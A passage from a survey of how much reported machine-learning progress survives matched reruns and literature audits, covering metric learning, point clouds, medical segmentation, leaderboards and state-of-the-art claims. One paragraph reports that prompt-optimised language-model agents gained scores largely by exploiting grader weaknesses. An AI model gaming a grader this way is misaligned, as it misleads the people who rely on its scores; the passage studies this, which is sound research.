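A published gain often combines several of these differences, and researchers have tried to measure how much of the gain remains without them. Some rerun the experiments, training old and new methods again under one protocol. This isolates each method's effect, but only for the methods and settings they had time to try. Others audit the literature, collecting published scores and checking whether they agree. An audit can cover hundreds of papers, but it usually can't explain why two scores differ.

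### Metric learning from 2006 to 2019

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, each represented by a vector called an embedding. Image search and face verification rely on it, because they have to handle classes that were absent from training. Most papers in the field propose a new loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images:

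$$L=[d_p-m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}}-d_n]_+.$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance between two images of the same class, $d_n$ is the distance between two images of different classes, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero when same-class pairs are closer than $m_{\text{pos}}$ and different-class pairs are farther apart than $m_{\text{neg}}$. The triplet loss, from the same year, requires an image to be closer, by some margin, to an image of its own class than to an image of another class.

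Later papers often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested those claims in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* on three standard datasets: CUB200 (the bird photographs used in few-shot learning), Cars196 and Stanford Online Products (SOP). The usual score is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

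The papers had used different feature extractors, all pretrained on ImageNet. Musgrave and colleagues measured how well each extractor did before any training on the task:

| Dataset | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 | BN-Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 41.1 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Cars196 | 33.9 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| SOP | 45.2 | 52.9 | 50.7 |

One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared its results with GoogLeNet scores, which gave it an advantage of 7.6 points on CUB200. Most papers described a simple way of cropping training images, but the published code for some used a more effective one. The code for a 2019 paper also froze the extractor's normalisation parameters, which the paper doesn't mention. According to a comment in the code, the benefit is 2 points on CUB200.

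Most papers also had no validation set. They trained on half of the classes, checked accuracy on the other half at regular intervals, and reported the best result.

Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that implemented the contrastive and triplet losses weakly. It used only $N/2$ pairs from a batch of $N$ images, which would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the losses.

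For their own comparison, Musgrave and colleagues trained every loss on BN-Inception with the same cropping, optimiser and embedding size. They chose each loss's settings through 50 rounds of automatic search, using four-fold cross-validation on the training classes. They then trained each loss ten times with its best settings and tested it on the half of the classes not used for training. The table shows eight of the 14 variants they tested. Each score comes from joining the embeddings of the four networks from cross-validation.

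| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

On CUB200, no later loss beat the contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues describe the overall trend as relatively flat, which fits CUB200 better than Cars196 or SOP. On Cars196, CosFace and ArcFace beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points and make about a fifth fewer errors. On SOP, ArcFace leads it by 3.1 points, SoftTriple by 3.0 and ProxyNCA by 2.8. These gains are far smaller than a doubling, but the 95% confidence intervals extend at most about half a point on either side, so retraining noise can't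 explain them.

The five best losses on SOP all compare an image with a learned vector for each class. Pairwise losses instead compare images within a batch, and their batches each contained only eight of SOP's more than 11,000 training classes. That may explain the difference on SOP, but it can't explain the one on Cars196, which has only 98 training classes.

Joining four networks changed the scores more than the choice of loss did. Single networks trained with the contrastive loss averaged 59.7 on CUB200, and joining four raised the score to 68.1, a gain of 8.4 points. The best and worst losses are 5.0 points apart. The joined embedding is also longer, with 512 numbers instead of 128. Before training, length alone made little difference on CUB200, where BN-Inception scored 51.1 with 512 numbers and 50.5 with 128, but the longer embedding added about 3.5 points on the other two datasets.

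Equal conditions can still favour some methods. FastAP came last on CUB200 with batches of 32 images, but did about as well as the others with batches of 256. Anyone using FastAP would choose the larger batch, so comparing all the methods at 32 understates how well it can perform.

### The same gain on two extractors

An earlier rerun shows how much the answer can depend on the extractor. Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, listed the conditions behind published CUB200 scores and then retrained 12 methods, most of them on both BN-Inception and ResNet50. Five of the methods were:

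| Method | Published conditions | Published | Rerun, BN-Inception | Rerun, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | GoogLeNet, 64 numbers | 42.6 | 50.9 | 48.2 |
| N-pairs | GoogLeNet, 64 numbers | 45.4 | 53.7 | 56.1 |
| Margin | ResNet50, 128 numbers | 63.6 | 51.3 | 59.6 |
| Proxy-softmax | BN-Inception, 512 numbers | 55.3 | 58.3 | 63.5 |
| Ranked list | BN-Inception, 512 numbers | 57.4 | 51.4 | 50.2 |

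A natural way to express what remains of a gain is

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{gain under matched conditions}}{\text{reported gain}}.$$

The margin loss leads the triplet loss by 21.0 points in the published scores. In the rerun, it leads by 0.4 points on BN-Inception and 11.4 on ResNet50, which are 2% and 54% of the published lead. Both comparisons are matched, and neither is more correct than the other. A single percentage would not show that the margin loss works much better with ResNet50.

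Fehérvári and colleagues write that most methods gained little from ResNet50 or got worse, with the margin loss as the only exception. But in their results, seven of the ten methods tested on both networks improved by 2.4 to 8.3 points with ResNet50, and three got worse.

Proxy-softmax kept its advantage, retrieving images best on all three datasets, but it used 2,048 binary numbers per image where most methods used 64 floating-point numbers. Both take up the same storage, which is a reasonable way to match methods for a search engine, but the embeddings differ in length. DREML, an ensemble method, scored 75.9 on Cars196 in a version with a smaller embedding, compared with 84.2 in the original paper.

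### Point clouds and a gain that grew

Matching conditions can also make a gain larger. A point cloud is a set of points on an object's surface, like those a laser scanner records. Published accuracy at classifying point clouds from ModelNet40, a dataset of 40 kinds of object, rose from 89.2% for PointNet in 2017 to 93.6% for RSCNN in 2019. Goyal, Law and colleagues (2021) examined how much of this gain came from the networks themselves in *Revisiting Point Cloud Shape Classification with a Simple and Effective Baseline*.

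RSCNN's protocol favored high scores. Its developers tested the network after every pass through the training data and kept the version with the best test score. They then averaged its predictions over randomly rescaled copies of each object, repeated this 300 times, and reported the highest accuracy. Goyal and colleagues ran every network under three protocols: the older PointNet++ protocol, RSCNN's, and their own, which used the best training choices but neither averaged predictions over copies nor used test scores to choose which version to keep.

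| Network | PointNet++ protocol | RSCNN protocol | No test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.2 |
| PointNet++ | 90.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| DGCNN | 90.5 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| RSCNN | 90.2 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| SimpleView | 91.0 | 93.2 | 93.0 |

PointNet++ gains 3.3 points under RSCNN's protocol with no change to the network. Without feedback from the test set, it also scores higher than the later DGCNN and RSCNN. Goyal and colleagues could run only the simpler of RSCNN's two versions, because the code for the other hadn't been released, and they declined to rank the older networks firmly.

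PointNet++ leads PointNet by 0.9 points under the old protocol and by 3.5 points without test feedback, so the old protocol understated a real improvement. The old training procedure rotated objects at random, which hurts on a dataset where all objects face the same way. Replacing that procedure added 2.3 points to PointNet++ and only 0.1 to PointNet.

The breakdown also shows the effect of tuning with test feedback. With the old training procedure, keeping the version with the best test score raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on the network, which is as large as many of the gains between papers.

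SimpleView, a simple baseline that Goyal and colleagues built from existing parts, turns the points into six depth images and classifies them with a small image network. It matched or beat the specialised networks on ModelNet40. On ScanObjectNN, a harder dataset of real scans, it scored highest with 79.5%, compared with 77.9% for PointNet++ and 68.2% for PointNet. The improvement that remained on ModelNet40 was therefore larger on ScanObjectNN.

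### Medical segmentation and the missing baseline

In 3D medical segmentation, a system marks organs or tumours in a scan. nnU-Net, a common baseline since 2018, automatically configures a standard convolutional network for each dataset. Many later papers claimed to beat it with newer designs, including transformers and Mamba, a type of layer for processing long sequences. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 configurations on six datasets, using five-fold cross-validation with the same folds for every method. The table gives Dice scores for seven of the configurations on scans of kidneys (KiTS), abdominal organs (AMOS) and hearts (ACDC).

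| Method | KiTS | AMOS | ACDC | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | 86.0 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 9 |
| nnU-Net, larger residual version | 88.2 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 35 |
| MedNeXt | 88.3 | 89.6 | 92.7 | 68 |
| U-Mamba | 86.2 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 24 |
| U-Mamba without Mamba layers | 86.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 24 |
| SwinUNETR | 81.3 | 83.8 | 91.3 | 15 |
| nnFormer | 75.9 | 81.6 | 92.4 | 8 |

U-Mamba beats the original nnU-Net on all six datasets, by 0.28 points on average. But its developers also added residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers, and never tested the network with those connections but without the Mamba layers. Isensee and colleagues ran that test and found that the network without Mamba layers beats the original nnU-Net by 0.30 points on average, so the Mamba layers contribute nothing measurable.

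The transformers SwinUNETR and nnFormer did worse than the 2018 baseline overall. nnFormer beat it by 0.9 points on ACDC but trailed it by 10.2 points on KiTS. A paper that tested only on ACDC could therefore have claimed an improvement. Papers claiming better segmentation used a median of three datasets, so the choice of datasets can easily determine the result.

MedNeXt still outperformed the original nnU-Net on every dataset, by an average of 1.35 points. Larger networks also helped on the harder datasets. But part of MedNeXt's lead over the larger nnU-Net came from resampling scans to the same resolution in all three directions. When Isensee and colleagues did this for the larger nnU-Net, its ACDC score rose from 91.69 to 92.64, almost equal to MedNeXt's 92.65. On BTCV, a set of 30 abdominal scans, the same change removed about half of the gap.

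Some of the researchers behind this study also developed nnU-Net, and they ran most of the rival methods inside its framework. This is less of a problem because most of those methods were originally built there. The study also started nearly all networks from random weights, which matters more for some rivals. STU-Net was designed for pretraining, and its largest tested version scored 85.8 on KiTS without pretraining and 88.3 with it. The comparison is a fair test of architectures on datasets of this size, but it doesn't show which system a hospital should use.

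Isensee and colleagues also rated the datasets by dividing the spread of scores between methods by the spread between folds of the same method. BTCV's ratio was 0.94, which suggests that noise could hide real differences there. ACDC's was 3.57, and they recommend it. But ACDC's ratio falls to 1.02 without three configurations from a rival framework, two of which did very badly on that dataset. The measure also somewhat understates how well a dataset can distinguish methods, because all methods share the same folds and a hard fold lowers all their scores together.

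### Five models for images and text

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* compares five models pretrained on captioned images for tasks such as answering questions about a picture. Single-stream models process text and image together from the start, while dual-stream models first process each separately. The paper on ViLBERT, a dual-stream model, had reported that two streams were better, and the paper on UNITER, a single-stream model, the opposite.

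*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) compares five models trained on the same 2.8 million captioned images, with the same frozen image extractor and training objectives. The published gaps between the models narrowed considerably. Across ten pretraining runs per model, ViLBERT and the three single-stream models differed significantly on only one of five measures, finding the right caption for a photograph.

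The comparison left out LXMERT, the other dual-stream model, because it was still improving after the 10 passes through the data that the common protocol allowed. Its developers had trained it for 20. LXMERT's first run scored 62.5 on caption retrieval, about 10 points below its average over ten runs. A comparison based on that run alone would have greatly overstated LXMERT's weakness, even with everything else matched.

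One difference between the models remained when conditions were matched. The three single-stream models differed only in the embedding layer, which prepares words and image regions for the rest of the network. VisualBERT's layer omits each region's position in the picture. On a task of picking out the object a phrase describes, VisualBERT scored 69.7 and UNITER 71.9, and UNITER's advantage remained significant over repeated runs. The papers had paid little attention to this layer. UNITER's developers had presented their training objectives as its main contribution, but here all the models shared the same objectives.

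### Gains that came from the evaluation

The largest gains can be the least reliable, because an evaluation error can easily raise a score more than a good idea does. Dani and Liebe (2026) reported that a short extra round of training on unlabelled brain recordings improved epileptic seizure detection by 36.2 AUROC points for one pretrained network, BIOT, and 29.5 for another, CBraMod. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, examined the published code.

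By default, the code loaded the pretrained weights for the baseline but started the extra training from random weights. When both started from the pretrained weights, and a matched classifier was applied to the network's output, BIOT's gain was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to 2.6. CBraMod's gain was 0.01. CBraMod's baseline had also been too low, at 65.4, because the classifier took its input from the wrong layer while random parts of the network were switched off. Correcting this raised it to 92.0.

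On a test set of only two patients, frozen pretrained BIOT scored 41.2 and 64.0, while the same network started from random weights scored 97.0 and 86.1. This odd result seems to come from the split, because the advantage of random weights disappeared when Johny and Sankoorikal averaged over five other divisions of the patients. The apparent gain therefore depended on both a mismatched extractor and an unusual split.

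The extra training may still help a little. Across 18 comparisons on two datasets, its average effect ranged from −1.1 to 5.7 points. Twelve of these effects were reliably within 3 points of zero, and the other six were too uncertain to judge. No configuration that Johny and Sankoorikal tried fully reproduced the original results table, so the errors in the code may not be the whole explanation.

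Some methods improve a language-model agent by repeatedly revising text such as its instructions and keeping the revisions that score best. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines the largest gains reported for such methods across 12 benchmarks and three models. In the 27 model-benchmark combinations where the gain exceeded 3 points, adding one sentence to the agent's instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically exploited a weakness in the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. The gains vanished once the graders judged answers by meaning or the benchmark's official evaluation was restored.

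### Comparing the numbers that papers print

Literature audits can describe a whole field, while reruns cover a handful of methods at a time. Corley and colleagues extracted 11,488 results from 152 papers on satellite-image models. Most papers that report the same result agree closely, but there are 47 disagreements of 5 points or more. Of these, 18 are at least 10 points and six exceed 20.

The ten largest disagreements all come from four small groups of papers, so they are not independent. Three of them, including the model with scores of 30.1 and 62.2, concern the same crop-mapping dataset, and the higher score in all three comes from a single paper. A stronger decoder in that paper could explain all three. In another case, a paper labels a baseline ResNet-50, but the baseline's scores match those that an earlier paper gives for a ResNet-18. Corley and colleagues say that none of these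 gaps proves a failed replication, because the papers don't describe their evaluations fully enough.

Even where the scores agree, readers often can't tell what caused an improvement. Of 126 papers that name their pretraining data, 94 use a combination that no other paper uses. If such a paper also introduces a new architecture, readers can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data unless the paper includes a controlled experiment. An earlier study by Corley and others found that apparent gains over ordinary ImageNet networks shrank or vanished once image sizes and data processing matched.

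Language models extracted the data for this audit, and five reviewers checked a sample of 37 papers. The reviewers agreed with 89% of the extracted entries. They agreed less with one another about individual results, mostly because they differed on how to label the evaluation. The audit uses that label to decide which results should match.

Ritzert's leaderboard for machine learning on graphs, from November 2026, covers 27,723 results from 885 papers. Although 67.1% of the papers analysed include a result significantly below an earlier published one, only 16.8% of individual results are that low. The two figures are compatible because a paper contains many results. If each had an independent 16.8% chance of being too low, a paper with $n$ of them would contain at least one with probability

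$$1-(1-0.168)^n,$$

which reaches 67% at about $n=6$. The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of baselines are poor.

In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert examined, replacing the printed baseline score with the best published one would close at least half the gap to the state of the art. On Peptides-struct, a dataset of small proteins, the original paper reported a low score for GCN, one of the simplest graph networks. Better tuning later brought GCN up to the state of the art, so graph transformers' advantage over it had looked larger than it was.

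The 67.1% probably overstates the problem, because Ritzert compares each result with the best earlier one. If 20 groups rerun a baseline equally well, the highest score will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so some properly run baselines will look too low by comparison. When neither paper gives a standard deviation, any difference counts as significant. The leaderboard also matches methods by name, although two networks called GCN can differ in design, and it may merge results from different protocols. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the automatically extracted results were correct, but the system had found only 63.9% of those it should have.

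### Why audited fields aren't a random sample

Averaging these findings would not give a reliable estimate of how much of machine learning's reported progress is real, because researchers tend to audit fields where they already suspect a problem. A finding that old methods are as good as new ones is also more surprising, and probably easier to publish, than a finding that progress is sound. Researchers made the few-shot and zero-shot comparisons described earlier because they doubted the published rankings. ImageNet is a counterexample, since its long-run gains carried over to new test images.

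Audits also tend to focus on crowded benchmarks, where many methods differ only slightly, so rankings are fragile even when the field has advanced over a longer period. Part-of-speech taggers clearly improved over 18 years, but one step between neighbouring methods almost never reproduced.

The people who run an audit may also have a stake in its results. Isensee and colleagues were defending a baseline that some of them had built, and Goyal and colleagues were introducing one of their own. Both groups had more experience with their own systems than with the competing systems they tuned. That doesn't make their results wrong, and both published code that others can check.

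Reruns depend on what other researchers release. Of the 152 satellite-image papers, 39% provide no trained weights, and rebuilding a large pretrained model is too expensive for most groups. Methods that nobody else can run are therefore missing from most reruns, and their gains could be either more or less reliable than those of the tested methods.

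## Reporting practices that make results comparable

When the scores in a results table come from experiments run under different conditions, researchers can rerun experiments until the conditions match, or print the conditions beside each score. Rerunning takes computing time but can show which method is better. Printing the conditions takes almost no effort, but a reader who learns that two rows used different feature extractors still doesn't know which method would score higher with the same one.

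### Changing one component at a time

The surest way to fix mismatched extractors is to rerun the baselines on the extractor that the new method uses. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) did this for domain generalisation, where the test images are of a different kind from the training images. Its software, DomainBed, runs nine methods on seven datasets. It uses ResNet-50 for all the datasets except two small collections of digits, with the same image augmentation and 20 randomly drawn settings per method. The paper repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

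The plain baseline, ERM, trains one network on all the training images together. It averaged 67.0%, and the best of the other methods averaged 67.2%. ERM also beat the best published scores, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on the PACS dataset. But most earlier work on PACS had used the smaller ResNet-18, so that comparison has the mismatch between networks that DomainBed removes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledged this and didn't treat ERM's higher scores as a refutation of the earlier methods.

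They also found that a method's score can depend on how researchers choose its settings. The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST, a digit dataset where the link between colour and label changes between domains. The IRM method looks for features on which the same classifier works in every training domain.

| Images used to choose settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
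| Each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM leads by 11.7 points when researchers tune on the test domain but trails slightly when they tune on held-out training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore recommend that every method include a rule for choosing its settings and that authors label any result tuned on the test domain.

A paper that changes several components at once also has to show which of them helped. Testing every combination of $n$ changes takes $2^n$ runs, but removing one change at a time from the finished system takes only $n+1$. For a new extractor, loss and augmentation, that is four runs instead of eight. These runs show what each part adds to the final system, though they don't measure every interaction. The reviewers' checklist in *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) calls for this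 kind of evidence, to show how much of a claimed improvement comes from tricks unrelated to the main contribution. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues), a review of 107 surveys of evaluation problems, describes a set of training tricks that raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by four points, past newer and supposedly better networks.

Pretraining overlap remains a problem even when every method uses the same extractor. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined DomainBed's ResNet-50, which is pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, training only the last layer gave 67.9%, while fine-tuning the whole network gave 65.5%. They concluded that much of the score came from the pretraining. With MoCo-v2 weights, which are pretrained without labels, training only the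 last layer gave 43.4% and fine-tuning the whole network gave 57.3%.

Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods on weights of this second kind, or on random weights if the dataset is large enough. When they did this, the ranking of ten methods changed. Some overlap remains, because MoCo-v2 also learned from photographs, and its features may be too weak when only the last layer is trained. Someone choosing a system to use would also prefer the weights that score higher. The proposal suits research on what a method adds, which could report results for both kinds of weights.

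### Labels for ensembles and lists for splits

A table can show the effect of ensembling by listing the single model and the ensemble in separate rows, each with the number of networks and the compute used per test item. Google's Inception-v4 paper and TabArena both separate single-model results from ensemble results. For a language model, the row label should give the number of answers sampled and how the system combined them or chose among them.

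Dehghani and colleagues note that the top entries on a benchmark are often ensembles or other very complex systems, which can hold first place for years and draw attention away from simpler ideas. They suggest giving credit for simplicity in the ranking, and cite a proposal to report model size, energy use and response time with every score. Those figures would help readers spot an unlabelled ensemble, since five equal networks have five times as many weights as one. A bonus for simplicity is harder to defend, because somebody has to decide how many points of accuracy a smaller model is worth, whereas separate rows for single models and ensembles let readers decide for themselves.

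Authors should publish the identifiers of all training, validation and test items. "80/10/10" describes an enormous number of possible splits, and a random seed identifies one of them only if the code, software version and data order stay the same. This condition is easy to break by accident, as happened with the Russian language model whose validation rows changed. Publishing the identifiers avoids this problem and lets others check for overlap with pretraining data.

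Authors can also publish each model's answer to each item. Recording right or wrong for 10,000 items takes little more than a kilobyte and lets later researchers run a paired test against a baseline without retraining it. Authors who use many random splits need to publish a list of results for each split and use a test that accounts for the data the splits share.

### Six recommendations for satellite-image models

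The most complete set of proposals comes from Corley and colleagues, who audited the satellite-image papers. They make six recommendations:

1. Release the trained weights under a named licence, or state what prevents it.
2. Test on a shared core of datasets that suit the model's sensors and intended tasks, and add others as needed.
3. Mark every baseline score as copied or rerun. Give the source and its protocol for a copied score, and the new configuration for a rerun one.
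4. Report the mean and standard deviation over at least three complete training runs where that is affordable. Otherwise, say that the result comes from one run.
5. Build one shared evaluation harness, maintained by a third party, with fixed task definitions and automatic checks on submissions.
6. If a paper changes more than one of the pretraining data, the architecture and the training algorithm, include a comparison that isolates the claimed change.

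The second recommendation addresses how widely benchmarks vary between papers. The papers used 401 different benchmarks, and of the 143 papers that could be checked, 50 used none of the ten most popular.

The third practice, marking copied scores, helps readers of a results table the most and requires no new experiments. Corley and colleagues consider a table unfair if its authors ran their own method but copied every baseline without notes on the protocol. The 2015 captioning table by Xu and colleagues had symbols for three kinds of mismatch, and a symbol for copied scores would take up no more space than one of those.

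Neither a copied baseline score nor a rerun is always better. Developers usually tune their own method well, so a copied score may show it at its best, but under different conditions. A rerun matches the conditions but may be poorly tuned. It is safest to report both. If the two scores are far apart, Corley and colleagues want authors to point this out instead of quietly replacing the published one.

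They don't want reviewers to reject every paper that misses one of the six checks. A reviewer should ask whether a missing check could change the paper's claim. For example, a paper that only introduces a dataset hardly needs an experiment that isolates an architecture.

### Objections to shared standards

Corley and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Some researchers expect results to become easier to compare as the field matures, but these figures show little sign of that so far.

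Others object that satellite data are too varied for one standard. A radar image and an ordinary colour photograph need different models, and crop mapping may need a whole season of images. Corley and colleagues accept this and propose a small core with separate tracks for different sensors and tasks. They also point out that variety can't explain the disagreements within a single benchmark, such as those on the crop-mapping dataset.

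A shared core may also encourage researchers to overfit to it. Corley and colleagues propose releasing new versions over time, with added tests on unseen places and later dates. This helps, but scores on a new version aren't comparable with those on the old one unless somebody reruns the older models. The second recommendation therefore depends on the first, because a model is hard to rerun when its weights are unavailable.

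Cost is a fair objection to repeated training and controlled comparisons. Corley and colleagues limit repeats to what is affordable, and their sixth recommendation is a single controlled run on a public dataset, which can be much smaller than the main model's training run. A small run is weaker evidence, since an architecture that helps with little data may not help with a lot, but it is still better than a comparison in which the architecture and the data change together.

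For private data, they ask authors only to state the constraint, and they agree that closed models can be valuable. But closed models make comparisons harder in later papers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the developers of Meta's first Llama model had to copy the scores of Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla because they could not run either model.

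### What a shared harness fixes

A common harness saves each group from writing its own evaluation code. Small differences in that code can change scores by more than the gaps between systems. Unstated choices in computing BLEU can shift a translation score by about two points, while the two best systems on one dataset were only 0.14 points apart, according to Liao and colleagues. SacreBLEU, a standard library, makes those choices explicit and repeatable.

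DomainBed standardises much of the training as well as the scoring. The Open Graph Benchmark (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) standardises the data and scoring for 15 graph datasets. Its software downloads each dataset, splits it and computes the score. The splits are designed to match the intended use, for example by dividing the data by time, species or molecular structure. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain, runs many benchmarks on many language models.

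| Harness | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open Graph Benchmark | Datasets, splits, metrics and scoring code | The model and how to train it |
| DomainBed | Datasets, main network, augmentation and number of settings tried | The method and the range of settings to search |
| Language Model Evaluation Harness | A default prompt and scoring procedure for each task | Which benchmarks to run, and any change to the defaults |

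Yu and colleagues point out that DomainBed's users can still affect a comparison if they see test results and then narrow the range of settings they try. They suggest testing each trained model on several domains, because settings tuned to one domain are less likely to suit them all. On part of the NICO++ dataset, the advantage from tuning on test images fell from 1.26 points with one test domain to 0.72 with three.

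For language models, the prompt is the most visible choice that a benchmark leaves open. Biderman and colleagues tested five models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using two prompt styles. In the cloze style, the evaluation software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each answer. In the MMLU style, named after another benchmark, the prompt lists the answers with letters and the model picks a letter.

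| Model | Cloze style | MMLU style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mixtral beats the smaller Mistral by 6.6 points in the cloze style and 8.9 in the MMLU style. But if someone compared Mixtral's cloze score with Mistral's MMLU-style score, Mistral would appear to be 15.7 points ahead. The choice of style also favors some models over others, since the MMLU style's lettered answers greatly help Mistral and Mixtral but bring GPT-NeoX and Falcon down to about the level of guessing. Because a benchmark's name alone doesn't identify the test, a paper should state the harness, its version and the task settings.

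Corley and colleagues argue that their field has only bundles of datasets. Two groups can download the same images and splits but write different training loops, crop the images differently and average the scores differently.

### A model that beats itself

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured how often unmatched prompts produce a false winner. They tested 15 open language models on 2,365 science questions, and 11 of those models on three more benchmarks. Every model answered every question under all 16 combinations of four instruction wordings and four answer-option orders, both without solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with two (two-shot).

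They then split each model's configurations into two halves and compared the halves as if they belonged to different models, so any winner was false. A pooled comparison, which averaged zero-shot and two-shot results, produced a winner in 18.7% of these trials. Li and Ni's own procedure computes a separate interval for each setting and counts a model as the winner only if both intervals exclude zero in the same direction. It produced a winner in 3.6% of trials (342 of 9,600).

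Both procedures used the same unmatched halves, so the difference between 18.7% and 3.6% comes from requiring the two settings to agree. The evidence for matching comes from another of their experiments, in which they simulated benchmarks where six equally good models faced identical conditions. The pooled comparison found at least one false winner in only 4.3% of those benchmarks. Adding more questions wouldn't remove the errors caused by unmatched prompts, because it would narrow the intervals around a gap that the prompts create.

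Requiring agreement means missing some real differences. In simulations with stable rankings, Li and Ni's procedure confirmed 89.5% of them, while the pooled procedure found nearly all. But pooling can hide reversals, which Li and Ni's procedure does not. Llama-3.2-3B leads Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points zero-shot and trails it by 16.6 points two-shot, and pooling reduces these results to a 6.4-point lead for Qwen.

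Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 pairs of models, and 15 of them involve the same Llama model. On the science questions, that model's two-shot accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89 when they supplied the solved examples as earlier turns of a chat. Most of the reversals may therefore reflect one model's difficulty with one prompt format, so they are weak evidence about how often rankings reverse in general.

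### Leaderboards after Papers with Code

For years, researchers looked up the state of the art on Papers with Code, a free site that linked papers to their code and collected their scores. According to Coursera, one of the site's creators counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a competing service. The old data stayed public, but nobody maintained the score tables.

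Visitors to Papers with Code ended up at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which added a section for trending papers. That section replaced only part of the service, because a list of popular papers doesn't show who has the best result on a benchmark. In 2026, Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, announced that he was reviving Papers with Code. AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results. When he announced this, he had covered only prominent papers. Hugging Face also hosts a mirror of a new Papers with Code site.

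A leaderboard that collects scores from different papers also brings together scores that aren't comparable. Ritzert reduces this problem on his leaderboard for graph learning by excluding unusual test settings and comparing only scores on the same metric, but he acknowledges that it may still mix results from different protocols. The site also helps readers compare methods by showing each paper's results beside the three best known ones and two simple baselines, even if the paper omitted them. One baseline is a plain neural network that ignores the links in the graph. On a small dataset called Cornell, its best known score beats every more complex method in 57.3% of the papers that use the dataset.

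### What a state-of-the-art claim should show

Even a well-matched table can lead to an exaggerated claim. In a position paper from May 2026, Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take "state of the art" to mean more than the best average. They may also expect the lead to be meaningful in size, to appear on most tasks and not to depend on a few of them. Oh tests these expectations on the tasks or datasets that make up a benchmark. If $\delta_t$ is the new model's lead on task $t$, the three measures are:

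- The effect size $d=\bar\delta/s_\delta$ is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads. It should exceed 0.2.
- The win rate is the share of tasks on which $\delta_t>0$. It should exceed 60%.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal erases the lead. It should exceed 20%.

In an invented example, a model wins two tasks by 5 points each and loses eight by half a point each. Its average lead is 0.6 points and its effect size is 0.26, so it passes the first test. But it wins only 20% of the tasks, and without the two it wins, it trails by half a point on average.

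Oh applied the tests to every pair among the top models on ten leaderboards. Of the 1,702 pairs, 52% failed at least one test. The share ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series benchmark scored by squared error.

The tests measure how widely a lead is shared across tasks, so a lead can fail one without being due to chance. If the leads follow a normal distribution, a 60% win rate corresponds to an effect size of 0.25 and a 20% breakdown point to one of 0.35, so the breakdown test is the strictest. None of these limits depends on the number of tasks. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, an effect size of 0.3 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level but would fail the breakdown test.

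Testing on many tasks still matters, because the choice of tasks is partly arbitrary. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of 55 models on the eight language tasks of SuperGLUE and ranked the models on every possible set of four tasks. Across the 70 sets, six different models ranked first.

Oh's advice is mostly about wording. If a lead is small or uneven, authors can write "ranks first on this benchmark" and add the win rate and effect size. Reviewers can check whether the claim matches the numbers, and should be slower to demand a comparison with the latest record holder. Leaderboards can show win rates or confidence intervals beside the average. Oh agrees that some researchers already know rankings are noisy, but bold claims help a paper get published, so Oh argues that conferences have to change the rules for everyone at once.

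### Which practices have evidence behind them

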